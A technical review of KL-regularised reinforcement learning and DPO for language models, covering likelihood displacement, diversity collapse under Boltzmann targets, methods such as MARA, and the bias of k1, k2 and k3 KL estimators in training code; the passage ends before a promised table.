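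Even a fully flexible model can learn a bad policy when comparisons are missing. In the earlier three-response example, suppose the data compare only responses 2 and 3. The loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. The policy (0.981, 0.010, 0.009) has practically the same loss as the target, but its expected reward is 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the reference model. Both responses in the data have become much less likely, and the probability has moved to response 1, which nobody evaluated. Reinforcement learning would quickly correct this because it would sample response 1 and receive no reward. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) warns that DPO has no performance guarantee when the data cover only some of the responses.

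Researchers call a fall in the probability of both responses likelihood displacement, and they disagree about its cause:

- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the lack of normalisation of the implicit reward, because training can't fully account for responses outside the data. It finds that the displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens, and proposes a regulariser that mainly corrects tokens with low probability.
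- *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar responses to other prompts. These spillovers can interfere and lower the probability of a preferred response.
- *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, blames an asymmetry in the gradient of the DPO loss.

These explanations are compatible, since the loss does not fix the overall level of the probabilities and the gradients determine which way they move. Some decline is also expected. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before they use DPO. The average log-probability of those responses must then fall, even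 if training reaches the right target. A falling likelihood is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and checking which responses have become more likely is more informative.

Random replies from tools or users cause a separate error in DPO. Xiong and colleagues show that the reward of a conversation with such replies contains an extra term, the sum of the differences between the value after each reply and the value expected before it. This term, which measures luck, doesn't cancel when two conversations are compared, but DPO leaves it out.

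For the assistant that can answer at once or ask a question, the immediate answer wins 5% of comparisons against conversations with a good reply and nearly all comparisons against those with a bad one. If good and bad replies are equally common in the data, the immediate answer wins 52% overall. DPO therefore trains the assistant to ask 48% of the time, although the correct figure is 1.8%. The comparisons show that a bad reply is worse than an immediate answer, but a loss by 11 points looks almost the same as a loss by 5 in a single comparison.

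When a tool's output is predictable, the extra term is zero. Xiong and colleagues trained models that solve mathematics problems by running code, and left the tool's output out of the loss because the model didn't write it. Their method raised the score of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. For unpredictable replies, they suggest training a value network to estimate the extra term, which reintroduces much of the reinforcement learning machinery that DPO was meant to avoid.

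## What the target distribution implies for diversity

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more accurate but less varied. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, measured both effects after training Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. On the Bird test, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.5%, but its Pass@16, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell from 75.0% to 67.7%.

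Li, Zhou and colleagues blame the mode-seeking nature of the usual reverse KL penalty. In runs without that penalty, like this one, they blame the lack of anything to preserve what the model had already learned. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame reverse KL in both cases, because maximising reward alone is the zero-temperature limit of a reverse KL objective.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, because their two-peak experiment showed that a flexible model can match a varied target by minimising KL in either direction. They therefore examine the target, and find that under common settings even a model that matched it exactly would produce little variety.

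### The odds between two answers

The target for a reverse KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so the logarithm of the odds between two responses is

ln[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

Suppose the reference model finds two stories equally likely, and a reward model scores them 8.0 and 7.9. At β = 0.1, the first story is about 2.7 times as likely as the second under the target distribution. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely. At that setting, the 0.1 difference in score effectively excludes the second story, even though it may be just noise in the reward model.

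*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same target to argue that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because every response that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. The probabilities do stay nonzero, but this doesn't rule out mode collapse in practice, because a model will effectively never sample a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

With a verifiable reward, all correct answers usually receive the same reward. The second term in the formula is then zero, and the odds between two correct answers stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.30 and by method B with probability 0.02, and otherwise gets it wrong. At β = 1, the target probabilities are 0.526 for A, 0.035 for B and 0.439 for a wrong answer. At β = 0.1, they are 0.937, 0.062 and 0.0001.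 Lowering β nearly eliminates wrong answers and makes B more likely, but A remains 15 times as likely as B.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise objects that the penalty forces the model to copy the shape of the reference distribution. *SAGE* keeps the penalty because removing it can let the model exploit flaws in the reward. Instead, it reshapes the reference using signals such as the model's uncertainty. This can work because the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers depend only on the reference.

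Adding an entropy bonus with weight η to the KL penalty also flattens the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y) / (β+η))

With η = β, the odds of 15 to 1 fall to √15 to 1, or about 3.9 to 1. The bonus flattens the odds between sensible and nonsensical text in the same way, which is a reason to keep it small.

If two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, one value of β can make them equally likely:

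β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂)]

In an example by GX-Chen and colleagues, two responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model. They are equally likely under the target distribution when β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The higher-reward response is 0.79 times as likely as the other at β = 0.15, and 1.8 times as likely at β = 0.10. With more than two responses, usually no single β makes them all equally likely. For the three responses with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, the first two are equally likely at β = 1.44 and the last two at β = 0.91.

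In the first version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues wrote that coverage depends mainly on factors other than the type of KL. They dropped this statement from the abstract of the revised version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), and now write that the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises. Both versions reach the same main conclusion, that common settings tend to specify a narrow target. When two methods earn equal rewards, their relative probabilities under the target depend on the reference model. If that model used both methods equally often, so would the target.

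### When the penalty disappears

As β approaches 0, the target approaches the reference model restricted to the answers with the highest reward. To see why, divide every weight π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) by exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward. The best answers keep their reference probability as their weight, and the weight of every other answer shrinks to zero. If M is the total reference probability of the best answers, each of them ends up with

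π*(y) = π_ref(y) / M

In the example, M is 0.32, and the limiting policy gives A a probability of 0.9375 and B a probability of 0.0625. Of all the policies that always answer correctly, it has the smallest reverse KL from the reference model, −ln 0.32 = 1.14 nats.

When β is exactly 0, the reference model drops out of the objective. Every mixture of A and B then earns the maximum reward, including always A and always B, so the training process determines which mixture the model ends up with. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this process for a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

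pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If both outcomes are correct, a is the same for both, so the more common outcome gains faster.

We can follow the example through training by treating all wrong answers as one outcome. Initially, the score for A rises 15 times as fast as the score for B. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, A is about 204 times as likely as B. B's probability has fallen from 0.02 to 0.005, even though B is always correct. The target gives B a probability of 0.0625 in the small-β limit.

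For a fixed positive β, the objective has a single best policy with finite odds, and the exact gradient leads to it in this simple setting. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' argument that collapse is inevitable whether or not training includes an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. But a weak penalty may take too long to matter. At β = 0.001 and odds of 204 to 1, it reduces the effective reward of A relative to B by only 0.001 × ln(204/15) = 0.0026.

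An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training dynamics matter even with a KL penalty. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL-regularised training across a range of β values, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the reference model preferred. The target distribution also favours 1, which explains some preference for it, but a run that ends with only 2s can't have reached that target.

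Sinha and colleagues found a similar gap in a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints. An agent could reach one by 35 paths and the other by 7. The full maximum-entropy objective would favour the first endpoint by 5 to 1, but GRPO with entropy regularisation sent nearly 100% of its samples there.

The target can't explain a fall in Pass@k either. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the target raises the total probability of a correct answer on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. At β = 0.1, a single sample from its target would be correct 99.9% of the time. Narrow targets explain why rare correct methods stay rare, but the lower Pass@16 on Bird must come from training that stopped short of the optimum or from poor generalisation to the test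 problems.

### Does a forward KL penalty help?

A natural response to the charge against reverse KL is to penalise KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target. At the optimum, with a multiplier Λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, every response the model can give satisfies r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ. Solving for π gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

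where Λ exceeds the highest reward, provided that some of the highest-reward responses are possible under the reference model. There is no general formula for Λ, but it is easy to compute for methods A and B:

| β | Penalty | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 0.526 | 0.035 | 0.439 |
| 1 | Forward KL | 0.530 | 0.035 | 0.434 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.937 | 0.062 | 0.0001 |
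| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.876 | 0.058 | 0.066 |

The odds between A and B are 15 to 1 in every row because answers with equal rewards have the same denominator. At the lower β, the forward penalty preserves more of the reference distribution, but in this example that means keeping probability on wrong answers.

With a forward KL penalty, unlike a reverse one, the target distribution can also give probability to responses the reference model cannot produce. This happens when such a response has a higher reward than any the reference model can produce and β is small enough. For example, if every response the reference model can produce has a reward of 0, one it cannot produce has a reward of 1, and β is 0.1, the target distribution gives that response a probability of 0.9.

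Nor does a forward penalty make training follow the gradient of a forward KL. To reduce the forward KL from a fixed target h, training moves in the direction Σ h(y) ∇ln π(y). With a forward penalty on expected reward, the direction is

Σ [π(y) r(y) + β π_ref(y)] ∇ln π(y)

The weight in brackets depends on the model's current probabilities, so it changes as the model learns. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed h gives the same gradient unless the problem is trivial, for example if the reward is constant.

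Li, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless got good results from a forward KL. They first had the original model attempt each training problem eight times. On problems it solved at least six times, they left out the reward and trained the model only to stay close to stored correct answers from the original model. They measured closeness with either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. On the remaining problems they maximised reward with no penalty. The table gives results in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Spider is a second database test, and the last column averages Pass@k on six tests of mathematics, which was not in the training data.

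| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the test closest to the training data, reverse KL preserved Pass@16 as well as forward KL did, and better than no penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reverse KL is a primary cause of lost diversity. Forward KL did better on Spider and in mathematics, where the main danger is forgetting. Li, Zhou and colleagues compare their method to rehearsal, and practising old correct answers plausibly explains its success there.

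These results don't conflict with the proof by GX-Chen and colleagues. Li, Zhou and colleagues removed the reward on the problems where they applied the forward KL, so training on those problems did follow a forward KL gradient. Preserving more of the original model can also lower accuracy with one attempt. When they applied the Jensen–Shannon term to all the training problems, Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model's score, but accuracy with one attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

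The loss does not always occur. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, average Pass@k rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL.

### Making all good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the target itself is varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response. From the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely and calls it the anchor, z. Every good response y then gets the reward

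r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. In the target, the extra reward exactly offsets a good response's lower reference probability, so all good responses have the same weight as the anchor z, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). In the example with methods A and B, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 1 to 1 + β ln 15, which is 1.27 at β = 0.1 and 1.0027 at β = 0.001. The target then gives each method a probability of almost exactly 0.5.

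In the "1 or 2" task, many MARA runs learned to give the two numbers almost equally often while using the right format. MARA worked with both reverse and forward KL penalties, whereas ordinary training tended to collapse with either.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer users' prompts, using a reward model to score its answers, and tested it on creative questions. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm on which they based their version of MARA. A second reward model scored the test answers.

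| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

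MARA had the highest test rewards and the most distinct answers, but RLOO had a higher training reward. Reverse-KL MARA's lead over RLOO in distinct answers is only about one standard error (roughly 0.25). Semantic diversity, measured by the distance between the answers' embeddings, was highest before any reinforcement learning and lowest for MARA with reverse KL, whereas the diversity of word sequences increased under every method. The size and even the direction of a change in diversity can therefore depend on the measure.

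The third test was drug discovery, where a model generates molecules as strings of text. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method, and counted the unique molecules above a reward threshold within 10,000 evaluations. At a threshold of 0.80, MARA found 6,834 molecules on the first task, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT alone, and 5,635 on the second, compared with 5,433. However, its molecules on the first task covered fewer structural groups, 59 compared with 67. The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with three weights on the reward, and at the middle weight REINVENT alone found more molecules in three of four comparisons. MARA's advantage is therefore modest and depends on the settings.

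MARA's target also has a theoretical weakness when responses are long. It gives the same probability to every string above the threshold, and a correct final answer can follow an enormous number of rambling or garbled explanations. A model that matched this target exactly would mostly produce such text. In practice, the model learns only from responses it already tends to write, and training stops long before it could spread its probability across all these strings.

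Sinha and colleagues avoid this by equalising probability across outcomes, such as final answers, instead of across strings. They divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the current group of samples, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes during training. At the resulting balance point, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the distribution is not a Boltzmann distribution. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the reward is a pass-or-fail check, all correct answers are equally likely.

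The method was tested on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, to measure how many of them the trained model could find. With GRPO, the model found 16% of the valid answers in causal inference, 32% in reconstructing three-dimensional structures and 10% in a task on logical rules. With the rescaled rewards, it found 44%, 90% and 61%. But the method needs a rule for when two responses count as the same outcome, and its frequency estimates are rough. On the causal task, with one setting of the limit on small frequencies, the model found 44% of the valid answers with groups of 16 samples, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64.

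Sinha and colleagues' chemistry results are hard to compare with those for MARA because the baseline, REINVENT, performed very differently in the two sets of experiments. On the second drug task, Sinha and colleagues report that REINVENT found about one molecule above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while their method found 1,478. In the experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues, REINVENT found 100 such molecules in only about 1,400 evaluations on a task with the same name. The much larger gain over REINVENT that Sinha and colleagues report therefore does not show that their method is better than MARA.

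### Matching a distribution and conditioning on a role

Other methods train the model to match a distribution over responses directly. *FlowRL* (2025) aims to match the whole reward distribution instead of maximising reward, and reports average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics tests. Li, Li and colleagues point out that *FlowRL* still minimises a reverse KL, to a Boltzmann target with a learned partition function. If the target causes the collapse in diversity, using a reverse KL should not prevent *FlowRL* from preserving diversity.

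Later comparisons did not reproduce the advantage. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues on six mathematics benchmarks, *FlowRL* averaged 40.2% and GRPO 42.5%. Sinha and colleagues found that *FlowRL* recovered fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. Both groups tested *FlowRL* as a competitor to their own method, so differences in tuning may explain part of the conflict.

Li, Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, computes a Boltzmann distribution over each group of sampled responses and adds a term that pulls the model's relative preferences towards it. They present this as an approximation of forward KL, but the term is a squared error, which they chose because it is more stable. All the responses come from the current model, so the term can't restore a kind of answer the model has stopped producing. The term also compares average log-probabilities per token. For two responses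 of 400 tokens, a difference of 1 in this average corresponds to a difference of 400 in the log-probability of the whole response. Matching the group distribution therefore doesn't mean the model samples whole responses in those proportions.

They tested DMPO on combinatorial problems such as finding short routes, and scored each solution against one from a standard heuristic. DMPO averaged 43.1% on problems presented as images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and 44.5% on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.5%. But the matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, practically the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining it with reward maximisation. These scores measure the quality of the solutions and don't directly show how varied they were. The DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model, which Li, Li and colleagues interpret as confident execution of varied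 strategies.

Diversity can also collapse without a fall in policy entropy. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied image generators that turn noise into a picture in many small random steps. A preset schedule fixes the amount of noise in each step, so the entropy of the steps can't change during training, but the finished pictures still became more alike. Tan and colleagues attribute this to reverse KL. But in their derivation, each update moves the model towards the previous model reweighted by exp(advantage), where the advantage is a picture's reward relative to others for the same prompt. Repeating this reweighting narrows the target each time, as happens when developers keep replacing the reference model, and that narrowing would explain the result equally well.

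*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead gives the model several targets for the same question. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles without describing the role. Each response earns a reward for quality. If it passes a quality threshold, it also earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar response by another role. Each role has its own prompt and therefore its own target, so each can give a narrow range of answers while the six together cover a wide one. Because the bonus depends on the other roles' responses, these targets change during training.

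After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, up from 18. On a set of open-ended prompts, the average distance in meaning between answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, the strongest competing method. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The gain depended on the training, because giving the original model the role numbers produced much less variety.

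DivPO's gains in variety sometimes came with lower quality. When the task was to propose a scientific paper, DivPO's ideas were more varied, but the original model's were better. With step-by-step reasoning, variety on a creative benchmark tripled, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The objective kept the ordinary reverse KL penalty towards the original model throughout training. The large gains in variety, like MARA's in the "1 or 2" task, therefore came from changing what the model was rewarded for, without changing the direction of the divergence.

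## How training code estimates and weights the KL term

The Boltzmann target describes where training leads only if the code applies the same KL penalty as the formula. A lot of widely used code applies a different penalty, and many recent training runs apply none.

### Three estimators

The penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, too many to add up. Training code therefore estimates the penalty by sampling responses from the model and averaging a function of their probabilities under the model and the reference model.

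The obvious function is the logarithm in the definition of KL. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained two alternatives that usually vary less from sample to sample. The three now go by the names k₁, k₂ and k₃:

k₁ = ln(π / π_ref)

k₂ = ½ [ln(π / π_ref)]²

k₃ = π_ref / π − 1 − ln(π_ref / π)

Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the trained model says "yes" with probability 0.8. The true KL is 0.193 nats.

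| | Yes | No | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k₂ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k₃ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

k₁ is right on average, but a single draw can be negative, and its standard deviation is almost three times the KL itself. k₂ varies least but is biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives its average as half the variance of the log ratio plus half the squared KL. k₃ is k₁ plus the term π_ref/π − 1, which averages to zero over the model's own samples and here cancels much of the variation. That makes k₃ unbiased, and it is never negative.

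k₃'s advantage depends on the two models being close. If the trained model said "no" only once in a thousand answers, k₃ would be 493 for that answer, and its standard deviation would be 15.6, against 0.22 for k₁. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that its variance can even be infinite.

A safer way to reduce variance is to compute the KL for each next token exactly, as a sum over the vocabulary. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) still samples responses, but at each position it averages over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one.

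### The gradient is a different problem

Training needs the gradient of the KL more than its value. The average of an estimator k depends on the model in two ways, because the model's probabilities appear in k and also determine which responses come up. For an unbiased estimator the gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln π]

Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation. If k is simply added to the loss, the software treats the sampled responses as fixed and returns only the first part of the gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and in the pseudocode of well-known papers.

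Suppose the model in the yes-or-no example has one adjustable score that raises the probability of "yes". The derivative of ln π with respect to this score is 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no", and the correct gradient of the KL is 0.222. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value pulls the probability of "yes" back towards 0.5. The table gives the two parts of the gradient for each estimator. Subtracting k from the reward produces the second part, because policy-gradient algorithms multiply rewards by ∇ln π.

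| | k in the loss, E[∇k] | k in the reward, E[k ∇ln π] |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0 | 0.222 |
| k₂ | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k₃ | 0.300 | −0.078 |

With k₁ in the loss, the reference model doesn't affect the penalty's gradient. Its probabilities are constants, so ∇k₁ = ∇ln π, which averages to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The penalty therefore only adds noise to the gradient, however large β is.

k₂ gives a wrong value but the right gradient, because differentiating the square gives ln(π/π_ref) ∇ln π. Liu and colleagues describe their proof of this equivalence with "k₁ in the reward" as the first, but Tang and Munos had already derived the same gradient a few months earlier.

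k₃ in the loss is the version that GRPO uses. Its derivative is (1 − π_ref/π) ∇ln π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest becomes an average over the reference model's responses:

E[∇k₃] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇ln π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL (which Tang and Munos call the reverse). In the example it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.300. It comes entirely from the term that was added to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any number λ would leave k₃ an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL, but it would also multiply the gradient by λ, so the gradient would vanish at λ = 0.

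So if a response is a single decision, GRPO's penalty leads to the target for a forward KL penalty, not to the Boltzmann distribution. In the earlier example with two correct methods and β = 0.1, wrong answers then keep a probability of 0.066 instead of 0.0001. Tang and Munos tested this on a problem with 100 actions and random rewards, and training with k₃ in the loss converged towards the forward-penalty target.

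Liu and colleagues compare the two penalties by the coefficient that multiplies ∇ln π for a sampled response. A positive coefficient lowers the response's probability.

| Policy's probability ÷ reference probability | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, ln(π/π_ref) | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0 | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| k₃ in the loss, 1 − π_ref/π | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | −9 | −99 |

Once a response is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, making it even more likely barely strengthens k₃'s push back toward that model. The push is very strong for responses that have become rare, but the model seldom samples them. Close to the reference model, k₃ and the reverse KL have nearly the same gradient. For example, if the reference model says "yes" with probability 0.5 and the trained model says it with probability 0.55, the gradient with respect to the logit of "yes"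 is 0.0497 for the reverse KL and 0.0500 for k₃.

### In the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained with human feedback, used k₁, and PPO implementations that follow it subtract k₁ from the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contrasts this with GRPO, which adds its KL estimate directly to the loss. It justifies k₃ as an unbiased estimator, but k₃ is unbiased only for the value of the KL, not its gradient.

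With k₃ in the reward (bottom right of the gradient table), the gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes "yes" even further above 0.8. k₃ is positive whether a response has become too common or too rare. "No" is now too rare and has the larger k₃, so it gets the larger penalty and becomes rarer still. k₁ avoids this because it is negative for "no", which turns the penalty into a bonus. Putting k₃ in both places also works, since 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222.

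The placement also changes the effective size of β. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, but does not divide the KL term. The penalty's weight relative to the original reward is therefore β times that standard deviation. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, the weight is 0.5β, and if one in sixteen is correct, it is 0.24β. The temperature therefore differs between prompts and changes as the model improves.

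### One token or the whole response

The KL for a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token, but its gradient is more than the expected sum of the per-token gradients, because an early token affects which tokens come later and therefore the KL at those positions. Tang and Munos point out that a loss that penalises each token separately omits this effect.

In the earlier example, responses 2 and 3 begin with a shared word that the reference model chooses with probability 0.4. With a coefficient of 1, the model's best policy after that word has an expected reward of 1.475 and a KL of 0.118. A penalty on the whole response subtracts this KL from the reward, which gives the soft value of 1.357 and a probability of 0.72 for the shared word. A separate penalty on each token leaves out the later KL, so the shared word is valued at the full 1.475 and its probability is 0.74. The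 gap is small here, but it can be larger in a long response, where the KL of many later tokens is left out.

Multiplying each token's ∇ln π by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end fixes this. Subtracting k₁ from the reward does so automatically if the algorithm credits each token with all later rewards. With k₃ in the loss, the per-token version averages forward KLs over text from the current model, whereas a true forward KL uses text from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that this per-token version isn't even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

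k₃ can also become very large when it is applied to a whole response at once. If a response is 10 nats more likely under the reference model than under the trained one, k₃ is about 22,000, while k₂ is 50. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k₂ for this reason. The paper trains diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once and so lack the usual token-by-token probabilities.

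### Samples from an older model

All of this assumes responses from the current model. Developers often make several updates on one batch, so most updates use responses from a slightly older model. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k₃ then no longer estimates either KL. According to Liu and colleagues, implementations that put the KL in the loss commonly omit the correction for these older samples.

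*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k₃ by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. This reweights the old samples and corrects the gradient. With fresh samples the ratio is 1, but its derivative is ∇ln π, so differentiating the product adds the missing second part. In the yes-or-no example, the gradient changes from 0.300 to 0.222. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses which weight each direction of KL and each estimator needs. Weighting each token by its own ratio still doesn't account for the token's effect on later ones. Weighting by the ratio for the whole response would fix that, but such ratios vary enormously when responses are long.

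### What difference it makes

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a small β. The correct gradient and k₃ in the loss gave about the same reward for the same KL, presumably because the model stayed close to its reference. With k₁ in the loss, the model moved further from its reference for the same reward. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, purely by minimising the KL between them. The two models started far apart, and k₃ made little progress. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the KL, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

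Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with fresh samples and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k₁ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k₃ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
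| k₃ in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

In their own test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that training with k₁ in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. The two results are consistent if the term adds only noise, which harms some runs but not others.

k₁ in the reward did better than the other stable option. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions outside the training data. For Llama, the figures were 16% and 4%. But the strength of the penalty can differ between the two options at the same β. Shah and colleagues also found that smaller values of β gave better results, and that k₃ in the loss kept the model closer to the reference in forward KL. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a looser constraint, which lowering β would also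 provide.

The effect on entropy is also unsettled. In Shah and colleagues' runs, k₁ in the reward led to lower entropy than k₃ in the loss. Liu and colleagues compared k₂ and k₃, both in the loss, and found slightly higher entropy with k₂, even though k₂ in the loss has the same expected gradient as k₁ in the reward.

### Training with no penalty

Setting β to 0 avoids these choices and has become common with verifiable rewards. DAPO, an influential open training recipe from 2025, omits the penalty so that the model can explore more freely. Omitting it also saves memory, because the reference model need not be loaded. Prime-RL, a popular training library, appears to have removed its KL loss, according to Shah and colleagues. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in some domains, such as mathematics, while others benefit from a stronger one.

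A paper may include the KL penalty in its formula for the loss even if training didn't use it. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, prints the GRPO loss with the k₃ term but lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 in its settings.

The evidence for dropping the penalty is fairly good for short runs on fresh samples. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best. A penalty can help when training and sampling run in parallel, which speeds up large runs but means that the model learns from old responses. On a number puzzle called Countdown, with a long delay between sampling and training, training without a penalty was unstable, and a coefficient of just 0.005 stabilised it with either k₁ in the reward or k₃ in the loss. Where a penalty lowers performance, regularly resetting the reference model can close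 the gap. ProRL, a method for very long training runs, combines such resets with k₂ in the loss.

With a very small β, the target is the reference model restricted to correct answers, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the filtered model. Dropping the penalty also removes this target, so a run ends up near the filtered model only if the training steps happen to lead there.

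### Small steps and a falling temperature

Some developers regard the limits that training algorithms place on each update as a substitute for the KL penalty. Suppose each step maximises expected reward minus η times the KL from the previous policy. This is the same as making the latest model the new reference after every step, so after k steps the policy is

πₖ ∝ π₀ exp(kr/η)

The effective temperature is η/k, which keeps falling as training continues. The table shows this at η = 10 for the three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

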